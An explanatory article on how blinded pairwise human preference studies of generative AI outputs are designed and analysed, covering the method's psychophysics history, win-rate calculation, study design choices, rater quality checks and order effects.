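# Blinded pairwise human preference studies of generative AI: design, win rates and what they can show

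## What is a blinded pairwise preference study, and where does the method come from?

In a blinded pairwise preference study, people compare two things at a time, without knowing where either came from, and say which they prefer. Researchers in generative AI use this method to compare the texts, images, sounds or web pages that different models produce for the same request. Psychologists and food companies used the method long before them. The result is usually reported as a percentage, and many papers and product announcements base claims of higher quality on it.

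Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) ran a small study of this kind in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*. They wanted to know whether a language model gives advice that fits the values it marks as important when asked. For a given personal dilemma, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to state which of ten broad human values (security, tradition, benevolence and so on) good advice should encourage or discourage, and then to write the advice. The advice often didn't match the stated values, so they built VIVALDI, a chain of AI model calls that checks an answer against those values and rewrites it. An automatic scorer gave most of the rewritten answers better marks, but it was essentially the same tool that had guided the rewriting. Asking people was a useful check because a rewrite could have raised the mark without any reader noticing an improvement.

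The researchers randomly drew 60 of the 500 dilemmas on which they had tested VIVALDI. For each dilemma, they took the answers of six versions of VIVALDI and paired each one with an answer that GPT-4o had written without it, which made 360 pairs. They randomly labelled the answers in each pair "Response A" and "Response B". The readers saw the dilemma, the target values and the two answers in a spreadsheet that didn't show which method had produced which answer. The researchers kept that information in a separate file, the private key, and used it only after the readers had finished. For every pair, the readers answered the question "Which demonstrates the stated values better?" by entering A, B or, sparingly, C for a tie.

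This example illustrates most of the field's terms. A *system* is an AI model or method under comparison, together with its settings. The eight systems here are the six versions of VIVALDI and two plain ways of running GPT-4o, one that answers at once and one that writes out its reasoning first. The *prompt* is the request that every system receives, here the dilemma, and the *output* is a system's response. A *rater* is a person who compares outputs, and a *judgment* is one rater's answer on one pair. A judgment is *decisive* if it names a winner and a *tie* otherwise. The *baseline* is the system that others are compared against, and *blinding* means hiding from the raters which system made which output. A system's *win rate* is the share of comparisons it wins, under some rule for ties (Rakshit and colleagues excluded them).

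If raters chose both sides equally often, the win rate would be 50%. The versions of VIVALDI that repaired only the model's written reasoning won 56.7% and 60.0% of the time against the baseline that reasons first. Those that repaired the reasoning and could then rewrite the final answer won 72.4% and 71.4% against the same baseline. The versions that rewrote only the final answer won 68.0% and 65.2% against a different baseline, which answers immediately. Each percentage comes from at most 60 pairs. Raters judged which answer fitted a given list of values, whether or not they liked the advice or thought it wise, so these win rates measure something narrower than overall preference.

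### Why a comparison and not a score

Instead of comparing outputs in pairs, raters could give each one a mark out of ten. Food technologists used scores like these for decades, and Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, described the problems. Some members of a tasting panel spread their scores over the whole scale, while others use a small part of it. Two members may use equally wide ranges centred in different places. A single judge is not always consistent either.

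Suppose a generous rater would give output X a 7 and output Y an 8, while a stern rater would give X a 3 and Y a 4. Both think Y is better, but if the generous rater sees only X and the stern one sees only Y, X wins by 7 to 4. Having every rater score both outputs removes this problem, because each rater's severity then affects both equally. A pairwise comparison also avoids it, because the same person looks at both outputs together.

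It helps less obviously with drift. Bradley quoted two food researchers, Harrison and Elder, who called the numerical scale a "rubber yardstick" because they had repeatedly seen a wide gap between two samples' average scores shrink when a third, better sample was added. The remedy was to give tasters reference samples with known scores, at more than one point on the scale. But extra samples tire the tasters' sense of taste, so a test with references can include fewer of the products being compared. Bradley also thought that when differences are very small, a scoring scale can suggest more precision than the judges have.

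This difficulty grows with a large and changing group of raters. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose comparisons for their public voting site because they thought it unlikely that so many different people would follow one grading scheme. Scoring is also hard when there is no correct answer to score against. A sum can be checked and a computer program can be tested, but there is no single correct letter of condolence. Three decades after the taste-testing paper, Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, presented the method as a design for cases where no natural measuring scale exists.

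Researchers give up any absolute measure of quality, because a comparison shows which output the rater prefers but not whether either is good. The VIVALDI study illustrates this because it also used an automatic scorer, which gives a rough absolute measure. The scorer rates agreement with the stated values, where 1 is a perfect match and random labels get about 0.30. Answers written after reasoning scored 0.43. The rewrites that beat them in 72.4% of decisive judgments scored 0.53, so raters were fairly consistently choosing answers that still fell well short of a perfect match.

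Ties also don't show whether the answers were good. The raters in that study could enter C when both answers kept to the values equally well or when neither was clearly preferable, so a pair of good answers and a pair of bad ones could both be recorded as C. Chatbot Arena has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", which recovers a little of the missing information.

Win totals also don't record how strong each preference is. A rater who slightly prefers A and a rater who finds B useless each add one win to A's total. The work also grows quickly as systems are added. Eight systems make 28 possible pairings, of which Rakshit and colleagues ran six.

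### From lifted weights to chatbots

In the first experiments that asked people to compare pairs, each comparison had a right answer. In the 1840s Ernst Weber, a professor of anatomy and physiology at Leipzig, studied how people compare two weights or two drawn lines (Dzhafarov and Colonius, 2011, *The Fechnerian Idea*). Gustav Fechner, who had taught physics at the same university, based a theory of sensation on such comparisons in his *Elemente der Psychophysik* (1860). In his largest experiment, a participant lifted two barely distinguishable weights, one soon after the other, and reported on the difference. Fechner then calculated the proportion of correct reports (Murray, 2021, *The Creation of Scientific Psychology*).

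The reasoning behind that proportion still underlies every win rate. A weight that is only slightly heavier than another will sometimes feel heavier and sometimes lighter, so one answer reveals little, but the proportion over many answers shows how easily the person can tell the two apart. An 1892 article, *The Psychophysics of Movement*, ranked this method the most accurate then in use, though it required at least 100 trials. Fechner counterbalanced his design, varying the conditions in a balanced pattern. Murray and Bandomir explain in *Fechner's Inner Psychophysics Viewed from Both a Herbartian and a Fechnerian Perspective* that he also knew the time between the two lifts and the choice of hand could distort the answers. He expected the proportion of correct answers to stay constant as long as the two weights kept the same ratio, but it rose as the weights got heavier. He explained that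 he had left the weight of the arm out of his equations.

Fechner could check each judgment by putting the weights on a balance. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), extended the method to things that no instrument can measure, such as samples of handwriting, children's drawings and opinions on public issues. He started from the fact that an observer shown the same pair on different occasions does not always give the same answer. He assumed that the impression each specimen makes varies around a typical value. The closer two typical values are, the more often this variation reverses their order, so the share of judgments that favour one specimen gives an estimate of the distance between them.

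In the simplest version of Thurstone's law, all impressions fluctuate independently and by the same amount, and the distance is

S₁ − S₂ = √2 · x₁₂

where S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale of quality, and x₁₂ is the point on the standard normal curve that has the observed share of judgments below it. The unit is the spread (the standard deviation) of the impressions. An even split gives a distance of zero, a share of 76% gives about one unit, and 92% gives about two. So size does come back in, but only by inference, and only as a measure of how often people mix the two specimens up. If every judgment favours the same specimen, the formula gives no finite distance at all. Thurstone, in *The Measurement of Value*, later picked out the law's complete independence from physical measurement as perhaps its main characteristic.

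Thurstone's law first applied to a single observer who judges the same pair many times. Most studies of AI outputs pool judgments from several people. Thurstone thought pooling was reasonable for practical purposes as long as the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular features. If half the raters strongly prefer long answers and the other half strongly dislike them, a 50% win rate does not mean that the two outputs are alike.

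Pooling judges' choices can hide disagreement between them, as it did in a small tasting experiment from 1952. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used the experiment to illustrate their model for paired comparisons, which gives each item a strength score and uses the scores to calculate the chance that one item beats another. (The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same model for chess players in 1929.) Two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three different diets, and each judge compared every pair of diets five times. One judge chose the first diet in only 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the other chose it in 7 of 10. When the results were pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons each, which looks like near indifference even though the judges had conflicting preferences.

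In food research, Bradley's 1953 paper distinguishes panels that detect differences from panels that measure consumer preference, and the distinction also applies to AI studies. Three to ten good judges are enough to detect differences, usually after intensive training, provided they can repeat their own judgments. A preference panel has to be large, untrained and representative of the market. An AI study in which a handful of colleagues say which output they like better measures preference with a panel only large enough to detect differences.

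Consumer-goods companies now have a written standard for the method, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test*. Its 2012 edition lists uses that include supporting advertising claims against a competitor and checking that a cheaper recipe does not put off existing customers. It treats preference as a response of the people tested, not as an attribute of the product like its hue. Unlike a judgment about which of Fechner's weights was heavier, a preference cannot be checked against a measurement and found wrong. The standard allows for both an overall preference and a preference on one named attribute, and the VIVALDI question is closer to the second.

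The method needed little change for machine-generated text. Raters compare two outputs instead of two samples of pork, and researchers hide the name of the model instead of the label on the packet. Studies of generated images, audio and video work the same way.

### Designed studies and open voting sites

Chatbot Arena, which opened to the public in April 2023, collects blinded judgments on pairs as the VIVALDI study does, but it works differently. A visitor types any request and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can keep chatting with both until ready to pick a winner, and sees the models' names only after voting. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models from some 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each.

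In a designed study, the researchers choose the prompts, recruit the raters and write the question. Rakshit and colleagues could therefore give every system the same 60 dilemmas and tell the raters which quality to judge. Their win rates apply to that quality in advice on similar dilemmas. Blinding would not have corrected for prompts that happened to suit VIVALDI, which is one reason to draw the prompts at random, as they did.

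On an open site, users supply both the prompts and the judgments. Chiang and colleagues set no prompts in advance because they wanted requests that people really make, and because a fixed set of test questions can leak into the data companies use to train their models. Voters write the requests themselves, so they know what each one was for. But each voter decides privately what "better" means, and the mix of requests depends on who uses the site. Up to January 2024, 77% of the conversations were in English. The site's operators also have to watch for unusual voting patterns, and Chiang and colleagues devised a statistical test that flags them.

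Agreement between raters is easier to study in a designed experiment, where several people can judge the same pair. On an open site, normally only the person who started a conversation votes on it. Chiang and colleagues had to bring in expert raters separately to find out whether others would have voted the same way, and they found good agreement between the experts and the crowd.

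## How is a small study set up, step by step?

Researchers who design their own study must make all the decisions that an open voting site leaves to its visitors. A poor choice at any step can shift a win rate by more than the real difference between the systems.

Five recent studies illustrate how much designs vary. *Command A* (Cohere, 2025) compares Cohere's language model of the same name with its competitors. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary chatbot answers with small web applications that a model builds on the spot to answer the same question. *OmniVR* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that restores the picture and sound of archive footage. *Endogenous Reprompting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests SEER, an image model that rewrites its instructions before drawing. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction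 Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models write worse stories when they receive the requirements one at a time.

| Study | Material | Raters | Question and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | about 800 prompts | about 65 per run | a mark from 1 to 5 for each output, then a five-point preference |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 prompts | 428 in all, three per pair, majority vote | seven criteria and an overall verdict, ties allowed |
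| Lu and colleagues | 129 clips, all 15 pairings of 6 methods | 12 professionals, 1,935 comparisons each | four criteria |
| Tang and colleagues | 40 instructions | 6, results averaged | one question with two conditions, a tie counts half |
| Singh and colleagues | 30 pairs of stories | one per pair | two questions, five-point scale |

### Steps 1 and 2: the claim and the prompts

A study needs a written claim that names the systems, the kind of request and the quality being compared. Without one, it is easy to run a comparison that tests something else. Tang and colleagues made two claims about SEER and needed a different comparison for each. The first was that SEER rewrites instructions better than other models do. To test this, they fed every model's rewritten instructions into the same image generator, so that only the rewriting differed, and SEER won 61% of the time against Google's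 Gemini 3. The second claim was that SEER is also competitive as a complete image model. They compared its pictures with those of other complete models, and it won 75% of the time against Bagel. That result can't show that the rewriting was the reason, because the rest of the systems differed too.

The claim also determines what counts as a fair baseline. When Chen and colleagues put their questions to Claude 3.7 in an ordinary chat, 26% of its answers included a small generated application. They removed the applications and kept the text, which makes sense if the claim is that people prefer interfaces to text. But the resulting 84% win rate does not show how often people would prefer the interfaces to Claude 3.7's unedited answers.

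Prompts should come from a rule that ignores how the outputs turned out. *CollabVR* (2026), which presents a method where a vision-language model helps a video generator solve reasoning tasks, instead picked the task in each category on which the automatic scores of its method and the baselines differed most. Raters preferred CollabVR to a single attempt by the generator alone in 91.7% of decisive judgments. The score gap on any one task could have favoured either side, but the automatic scores favoured CollabVR overall, so the widest gaps probably did too. The result suggests that people agree with the metric when it shows a big difference, but it is a poor guide to how often they would prefer CollabVR on an ordinary task.

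Researchers can safely select outputs by hand if they don't intend to rank the systems. For 50 of its 150 image pairs, *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) used the two best images the researchers could find among the outputs of three models. They wanted difficult choices to study where people look. A win rate from those pairs would be nearly worthless because the selection excluded each model's failures.

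The simplest rule is to draw items at random from an existing list. Rakshit and colleagues set the starting number of their random number generator to 123, so anyone with the same 500 dilemmas and code can draw the same 60. A small draw can miss a whole kind of request by chance, so some researchers set quotas first. Singh and colleagues arranged their 30 pairs so that each of six models and each of six genres appeared five times.

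Quotas also create a problem, because the mix of instructions affects the overall win rate. Tang and colleagues used two simple instructions (such as "carved entirely out of ice") for every three hard ones (such as "scary, yet undeniably cute"). SEER beat Bagel about 64% of the time on the simple instructions and 83% on the hard ones, or 75% overall. Reversing the proportions would have given 71%. Neither mix is wrong, but readers need to know which was used, and preferably to see the win rate for each type of instruction.

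Who writes the prompts also matters. Cohere had its annotators write new ones, to avoid any that had leaked into training data. It asked for complex requests and counted the demands in each, so that a summary scored one and a summary with a length limit scored two. Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.7 write their 100 prompts and used the same model to build the interfaces. They split the prompts evenly across ten topics and between short and detailed requests, but some called for things that plain text can hardly provide, such as a visualisation of a company's sales data. The generated interfaces won 93.8% of the time on data analysis and 50.0% on advanced AI topics.

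### Steps 3 to 5: outputs, disguise and positions

Every system should get the same request, comparable settings and the same number of attempts. Singh and colleagues gave all their models the same general instructions and ran them at the same temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of word choice. Cohere recorded which company's servers produced each competitor's answers, which is sensible because different hosts can run the same model with different settings.

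Researchers also need a rule for failed outputs. *RULER* (2026), which tested a model that writes drawings as computer code, counted a drawing that failed to appear as a loss to one that appeared. Leaving such pairs out would have favoured systems that fail often, because raters would have seen only their successes. Rerunning a failed request is more generous, because it gives the system another attempt. Singh and colleagues reran three stories that had hit a length limit, but these can hardly have affected the results of a study with 1,920 stories.

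Choosing the best output matters far more. *LiveSVG* (2026) describes a method that animates drawings by first generating a video and then fitting the drawing to it. The researchers tried three video generators. When they used the same generator for every drawing, LiveSVG won 66.7%, 64.3% or 51.0% of judgments against five earlier methods, depending on the generator. When an "oracle" picked the best of the three versions for each drawing, the figure rose to 86.7%. The researchers defend this figure by arguing that a user could preview the three videos and choose one. That is a reasonable claim about a person working with three generators, but the other three figures measure how the software performs unaided.

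This effect can be large. Suppose a system is as good as its baseline, so each attempt has an even chance of winning. If researchers make three attempts and keep a winning one whenever there is one, the system wins with probability 1 − (½)³, or 87.5%. This is an extreme case because the votes themselves decide which attempt counts, and it does not describe how LiveSVG's oracle chose. *PromptEvolver* (2026), on recovering the text prompt behind an image, avoided the effect by randomly drawing one of the three images each method had produced for each case.

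Some systems normally make many attempts. LiveSVG generates 10 to 20 candidate videos for each drawing and has a language model select one. This is acceptable because the user receives the selected result automatically, but it gives a baseline with one attempt a smaller compute budget. *CollabVR* addresses this with a second baseline, the best of four attempts by the generator alone. Against that baseline, the method's share of decisive judgments fell from 91.7% to 78.9%.

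Routine preparation of the samples can also favour some models. In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) compared twelve music models on ten-second instrumental clips. Where a model produced longer tracks, they used the ten seconds with the highest average energy, to avoid passages of silence. Listeners therefore heard the liveliest part of each track from the commercial models Suno and Udio, while models that produce only short clips got no such selection. Suno and Udio ranked highest. The selection can't explain their whole lead, because human-made reference tracks were cut the same way and ranked below them. Picking ten seconds at random, and picking again if they were silent, would have avoided silence without favouring the liveliest part.

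The next step is to remove anything that identifies the systems. Names can appear in captions, file names and web addresses, so *Scene-Graph Steering for Video Diffusion Models* (2026) and LiveSVG both replaced file names with meaningless strings. Chen and colleagues showed all the chatbot answers in the same custom chat window. Clues inside the output are harder to remove. One baseline in the scene-graph study played at ten frames per second, the default of its released code, and an attentive rater might learn to recognise it. Removing a watermark or a stock opening phrase changes the output being tested, so researchers should apply any such edit to every system and report it.

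Then the researchers decide which output appears as A and which as B, separately for each comparison, because some raters favour a position. They store the assignments in a private key, as in the VIVALDI study. If the key swaps two systems throughout, a 70% win rate becomes 30%, and nothing in the answers shows the error. Researchers can check for this in minutes by comparing a few pairs by hand with the original outputs.

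### Steps 6 and 7: the question and the answers

Overall preference and preference on one named quality can give very different results. When Chen and colleagues compared their generated interfaces with GPT-4o's chat answers, the interfaces won 80% of verdicts on visual appeal, 54% on how efficiently a user could finish the task, and 69% overall. A study with a single question would have produced only one of these numbers. For their music clips, Grötschla and colleagues asked "What music clip do you prefer?" and also asked which clip better fitted the tags (genre, instrument, mood) used as the prompt.

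A common compromise is to combine two criteria in one question. *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026) asked raters to choose the image that "better satisfies the prompt while preserving overall visual quality". Tang and colleagues similarly asked which image followed the instruction better while keeping the original subject. If one image follows the instruction and the other looks better, each rater has to decide how much weight to give each criterion, and the researchers don't find out what the rater decided.

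A study with several criteria can handle them in at least two ways. It can rank them, as *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) does for its raters: an answer must first do the task, grammar comes next, and creativity counts once the other criteria are met. Or it can ask about each criterion separately, as Singh and colleagues did for following the requirements and for overall writing quality. *CineRecon* (2026), on models that reconstruct film scenes, goes further and makes each criterion a separate task, so that a rater who has just decided that one version has the better camera movement is under less pressure to favour it on everything else.

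Instructions can also tilt the answer. The LiveSVG question asked which animation was better overall, but above it the researchers had placed a tip that workers should generally prefer complex, meaningful motion to near-stillness, even if the moving version had minor flaws. The tip had a sensible purpose, since a drawing that barely moves has few chances to go wrong and might win by default. But the researchers also describe the competing methods as staying closer to the original pose, so they had in effect told workers to value what their own method does best. They gave a similar instruction to the AI model they used as a second judge, so its agreement with the workers is weaker support than it seems.

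The material shown beside the outputs also matters. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), the prompt and any reference images stayed on screen throughout. In *Timeline-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on video editing, professional editors saw one line about the project's audience and purpose instead of the full brief, and said which version they would choose for the project. This is close to how a viewer sees a finished film, but an edit could ignore a requirement in the brief and still win.

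If the only answers allowed are A and B, every comparison has a winner, but raters with no preference have to guess. *WorldJen* (2026), a study of video models, forces a choice but lets raters call the winner "much", "clearly" or "slightly" better. The researchers wanted to stop raters from abstaining and still record how strong each preference was. However, "slightly better" can then mean either a faint preference or a guess, and no later analysis can separate them.

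If ties are allowed, their number depends partly on how strongly the instructions encourage them. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* told raters to feel free to answer "both good" or "both bad". The multilingual *Aya Model* (2024) reused those instructions almost word for word but told raters to use ties sparingly, only if they really couldn't decide, so comparing the share of ties in the two studies would mean little. *Aya Model* also had an option for incomprehensible prompts, and *Timeline-Bench* had "cannot assess", with a reason. With such options, raters don't have to record a broken file as a tie. The video editors in *Timeline-Bench* used "cannot assess" for only 7 of 2,589 judgments.

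Cohere used a five-point scale, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", but treated "much" and "slightly" better alike when it counted wins. It found that using all five points did not change the ranking of models but made annotators more confident in their answers. Its annotators also gave each output a mark from 1 to 5 before stating a preference, which preserves some information about absolute quality that a comparison alone would lose. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, raters gave marks only after choosing between outputs. Marking first probably makes people read each answer more carefully, but it may also commit them, since few people who have just given one answer a 4 and the other a 3 will then prefer the 3. Researchers who mainly want the preference might do better to ask for it first.

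### Steps 8 to 10: raters, checks and the analysis plan

A budget of 300 judgments, for example, could cover 300 prompts with one rater each or 100 prompts with three. Research on this trade-off conflicts. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that one rating on each document gave consistently more stable results than two ratings on half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) supports using fewer items, with as many as 100 responses on each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that more raters are needed when the analysis accounts for each rater's habits carrying over from item to item. By one measure, the best number per item rose from 40 to 100 for safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 for ratings of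 toxic language.

The conflict probably arises from differences in how much people disagree. If nearly everyone would pick the same winner, a second judgment on the same pair mostly repeats the first, so a judgment on a new prompt is more informative. If people are split, as they often are over what is toxic, one judgment reflects the rater as much as the output. For a small study meant to support a claim about a broad range of requests, a reasonable compromise is to use many prompts with one rater each and have several raters judge a subset, which gives some indication of how much they disagree. In Singh and colleagues' preference study, each of the 30 pairs had only one rater. In their companion study, three people scored the stories in 50 other pairs and agreed only weakly.

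How pairs are divided among raters also matters, because if one rater handles every comparison with baseline X and another every comparison with baseline Y, a difference between the baselines may just be a difference between the raters. *RULER* avoided this by distributing 750 pairs at random among three raters. *CineRecon* compared 12 models, which makes 66 possible pairings, and each pairing came up seven or eight times per criterion.

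Lu and colleagues had all 12 professionals judge everything, which removes the problem. But 1,935 comparisons at half a minute each would take a rater 16 hours, and the rater's standards may drift over that time. At the other extreme, Grötschla and colleagues spread 15,600 comparisons over more than 2,500 people, who answered six questions each. *WorldJen* falls in between. Its seven raters took a break after every 50 pairs and worked through a queue that always put the least-judged pairs first, so every pair was covered without anyone having to finish the list.

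Paid raters sometimes click without looking, so researchers add checks to catch them. Grötschla and colleagues included a question that set a good music track against white noise. This catches people who aren't listening at all, but not those who listen carelessly. Repeating pairs is a stricter check. In the scene-graph study, each participant judged 40 pairs and later saw three of the early ones again with the sides swapped.

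How well a consistency check works depends on its threshold. Each batch of work in the LiveSVG study contained two repeated pairs, and the researchers removed workers who contradicted themselves on more than half of the repeats they saw. Someone who did one batch would have to contradict themselves on both to be removed. A person who clicks at random has an even chance of a contradiction on each, so three out of four random clickers who did one batch would pass. More repeats would help, but they use up paid time, and a stricter threshold would also remove honest people who found the two outputs equally good. Pairs with an obvious answer, like the one with white noise, avoid removing those people.

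The last step before anyone opens the key is to write down the analysis plan. It should cover how to treat ties and failed outputs, when to exclude a rater, which comparison is the main one and when to stop collecting judgments. Each choice has several defensible answers, and it is hard to choose fairly after seeing which one favours your own system. For example, the system built by Chen and colleagues had 75% wins, 8% ties and 17% losses against a simpler way of generating interfaces. Its win rate is 75% if ties count as losses, 79% if they count as half a win and 82% if they are excluded.

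Counting three raters as one majority vote is another such choice. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of preferring A, the majority prefers A about 65% of the time, so the same opinions look slightly more decisive. The statistical test also matters. *PromptEvolver* reports a one-sided test, which tests only whether the new method is better. Its p-value is typically half that of a two-sided test, and a smaller p-value counts as stronger evidence, so a one-sided test is fair only if the researchers chose it before seeing which way the votes went.

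Rakshit and colleagues kept the key closed until the raters had finished. This alone does not protect the analysis, because a researcher can then open the key, compute the result under two rules and report the better one. Publicly posting a dated plan, known as preregistration, makes such changes visible. In a small team, one person can also hold the key while another makes all the exclusions.

### What changes with the medium

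Texts and still images are the easiest to compare, because both outputs can stay on the screen and the rater can look back and forth. The main problem with long texts is fatigue. With images it can be the screen, since a slight difference in colour may not show on a cheap display. In *Towards a Multimodal Aesthetic Agent for Photographic Reference Grading* (2026), which is about adjusting the colours and tones of photographs, all 30 participants used the same model of laptop with the same display setup. This removes one source of noise, but a preference that depends on a good screen may not hold on an old phone.

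Raters can't judge two pieces of music playing at once, so they hear one after the other and compare the second with their memory of the first, much as Fechner's participants did with weights. Grötschla and colleagues used ten-second clips, which are short enough to remember. But ten seconds is too short to show whether a song develops or just repeats itself, so the ranking applies only to short clips.

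Lu and colleagues played both versions of a video clip side by side and in sync, so that raters could compare the same moment in each. This works well for restoration, where both versions show the same events, but less well when two systems have staged a scene differently. Raters can also follow only one soundtrack at a time. The LiveSVG animations were silent and looped, and workers could replay them at will.

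With video, people may also vote before they have seen enough. *Scene-Graph Steering for Video Diffusion Models* kept the answer buttons locked until both clips had played for 3.5 seconds. *Timeline-Bench* has longer material, in which a bad cut may come near the end, so the editors had to watch both versions to the end at normal speed with the sound on. They couldn't skip ahead during the first viewing. These controls ensure that the videos play, but people may still not watch them.

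Raters need to use a website before they can judge it, because a screenshot doesn't show whether the buttons work. Chen and colleagues therefore had raters try out the interfaces. But each person clicks on different things, so two raters who disagree about a pair may have seen different parts of it. The raters also hadn't written the prompts, and a rater with no interest in learning the piano is a poor judge of a piano tutor. The researchers ran an additional test in which people brought their own questions.

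In a study of agents, meaning systems that carry out a task over many steps, raters can either judge the finished work or use the agents themselves. *Timeline-Bench* shows raters only the finished edit, which keeps the comparison simple but hides how long the agent took and how much help it needed. If the claim is that an agent is good to work with, raters have to do a task with each one. But somebody who has just planned a trip with one agent knows much more about the trip when they start on the second. Giving each rater a new task for the second agent avoids this, but the two agents are then answering different prompts, and only a larger number of raters can even out the difference.

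## Does it matter which output is shown first, and what does randomising fix?

Raters sometimes prefer an output because it appears first or second, on the left or right, or at the top or bottom. Researchers randomise positions because of this order effect. Randomising stops the effect from favouring one system, but the effect can still make two systems look more alike than they are.

### Order effects in consumer tests

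The best measurements of order effects in people come from consumer products. Hunt (1993), in *Effect of product branding, age and sex of rater*, analysed a commercial test in which 8,000 people in American shopping malls each compared two of ten chewing gums. They chewed each gum for 12 minutes, drinking a glass of water and waiting six minutes in between, and then said which they liked better, with no ties allowed. Each gum came first equally often, so people would have chosen the first gum half the time if order made no difference. They chose it 60.8% of the time.

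Half the participants got their gum unwrapped, without a brand name, and 63.4% of them preferred the first, compared with 58.2% of those who saw the wrapper. Hunt had predicted this difference, reasoning that a brand name gives people something else to base a hard choice on. Blinding may therefore leave more room for an order effect, which makes controlling positions more important in a blinded study. The effect was also stronger among women (62.6%) than among men (58.1%), the opposite of what Hunt had expected.

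The participants answered 15 further questions about the two gums, and the order effect varied by question. About 64% said the first gum had the better aroma, but only 54% said it was softer or sweeter. Among those who said one gum stuck more to their teeth, 55.5% named the second, which also favours the first gum because sticking is a fault. About 60% named the first gum when asked which had the longer-lasting taste, and about 60% when asked which left the mouth cooler. Both questions sound purely descriptive, but they ask about qualities people want in a gum. A plausible explanation is that people liked the first gum more and then credited it with other good qualities. If so, asking people who rate AI outputs about one named quality instead of overall preference would not protect a study from order effects.

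Either the first or the second product can benefit from its position. Hunt describes a 1972 review in which Penny and two co-authors counted the tests where one position led by at least two percentage points. In 247 food tests, the first product led in 60 and the second in 115. The review didn't give sample sizes, and a two-point lead means almost nothing in a single small test. But across so many tests, chance would have split the leads about evenly, so the imbalance is probably real. The review also covered household products and toiletries, where the pattern was reversed. Subtracting the food tests from the review's totals leaves 85 leads for the first product and 50 for the second.

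Timing may be part of the explanation. In a 1976 experiment by Jamieson and Petrusic, also in Hunt's review, people judged which of two tones lasted longer and tended to choose the second. A longer gap between the tones reversed the tendency, and telling people whether they had answered correctly removed it. Raters of AI outputs can't get this feedback because a preference has no correct answer.

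Order effects seem to be largest when the choice is hard. In 1956 Mitchell tested four pairs of whiskey samples that ranged from very different to identical. The preference for the first sample grew as the two became more alike, from not statistically significant for the most different pair to highly significant for the identical one. Day suggested in 1969 that people who can hardly tell two products apart fall back on cues that would otherwise not matter, such as the novelty of the first. Day's experiment gave only weak support, because it had 85 people per test and the order effect for an identical pair was not significant. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports a similar pattern in AI models that act as judges. Small preference studies often compare a new system with a close competitor or an earlier version of itself, and Mitchell's result suggests that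 order effects are largest in such comparisons.

Mitchell thought the order effect arose because the first whiskey stimulates the palate, which makes the second taste stronger and less pleasant. The effect disappeared among the half of participants who drank a warm-up sample before the test. Hunt objected that the last whiskey would still follow one more drink than the one before it, so the explanation needs some limit on how unpleasant a repeated taste can become. Reading has no obvious counterpart to the palate, but a practice pair is easy to add to an AI study and also teaches raters the task.

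People may also lean on order more when they decide quickly. Carney and Banaji (2012), in *First Is Best*, offered 207 people at a Boston train station a choice between two similar pieces of bubble gum, presented one after the other. Of those told to choose within about a second, 62% took the first piece, compared with 51% of those told to think about it. The groups were small (113 fast choosers and 94 slow ones), so the gap could easily be chance and is only weak evidence that thinking removes the effect. In another of their experiments, 123 people were introduced to pairs of salespeople and teams. They showed a preference for whichever came first on a reaction-time test, but not when asked directly. This is mildly reassuring for preference studies of AI, which ask people directly.

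### Order effects in comparisons of AI outputs

Measurements of order effects in human votes on AI outputs are few, and they range from almost no effect to an enormous one.

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a very large position effect among programmers. The researchers built a code editor extension that suggests two completions from different models, one above the other, in random order. The user presses Tab to accept the top one or Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, and the researchers count this as a vote. Across 11,604 votes, users took the top completion 86% of the time.

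The easier keystroke is an obvious possible explanation for why users favoured the top completion. Chi and colleagues argued that the choice was not automatic, because users who took the top completion spent a median of six seconds before accepting it (nine for the bottom one). But six seconds is also long enough to read the top completion and accept it without looking at the other. These users were trying to get their work done, so they had little reason to keep reading once they found a suggestion that was good enough. A paid rater whose task is to compare two texts has more reason to read both, so 86% is probably far above what an ordinary preference study would find.

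For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected judgments on pairs of chatbot answers, with three to five annotators for most pairs. The combined verdict favoured Response 2 in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%. This could be a small order effect in favour of the answer read last, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, and the totals can't separate the two explanations. *PerSo* (2026), which tests how well people and models judge attempts at persuasion, has a similar problem. Its human annotators' choices are weak evidence about order effects because the correct answer was usually in second place.

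Showing each pair in both orders avoids this problem. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this with 75 crowdworkers, who compared answers to 25 questions. Each worker judged 15 pairs of answers and then the same pairs with the positions swapped, all in one set. If a worker chose the same position both times, and so picked different answers, the researchers counted it as order bias. This happened in 20% of pairs.

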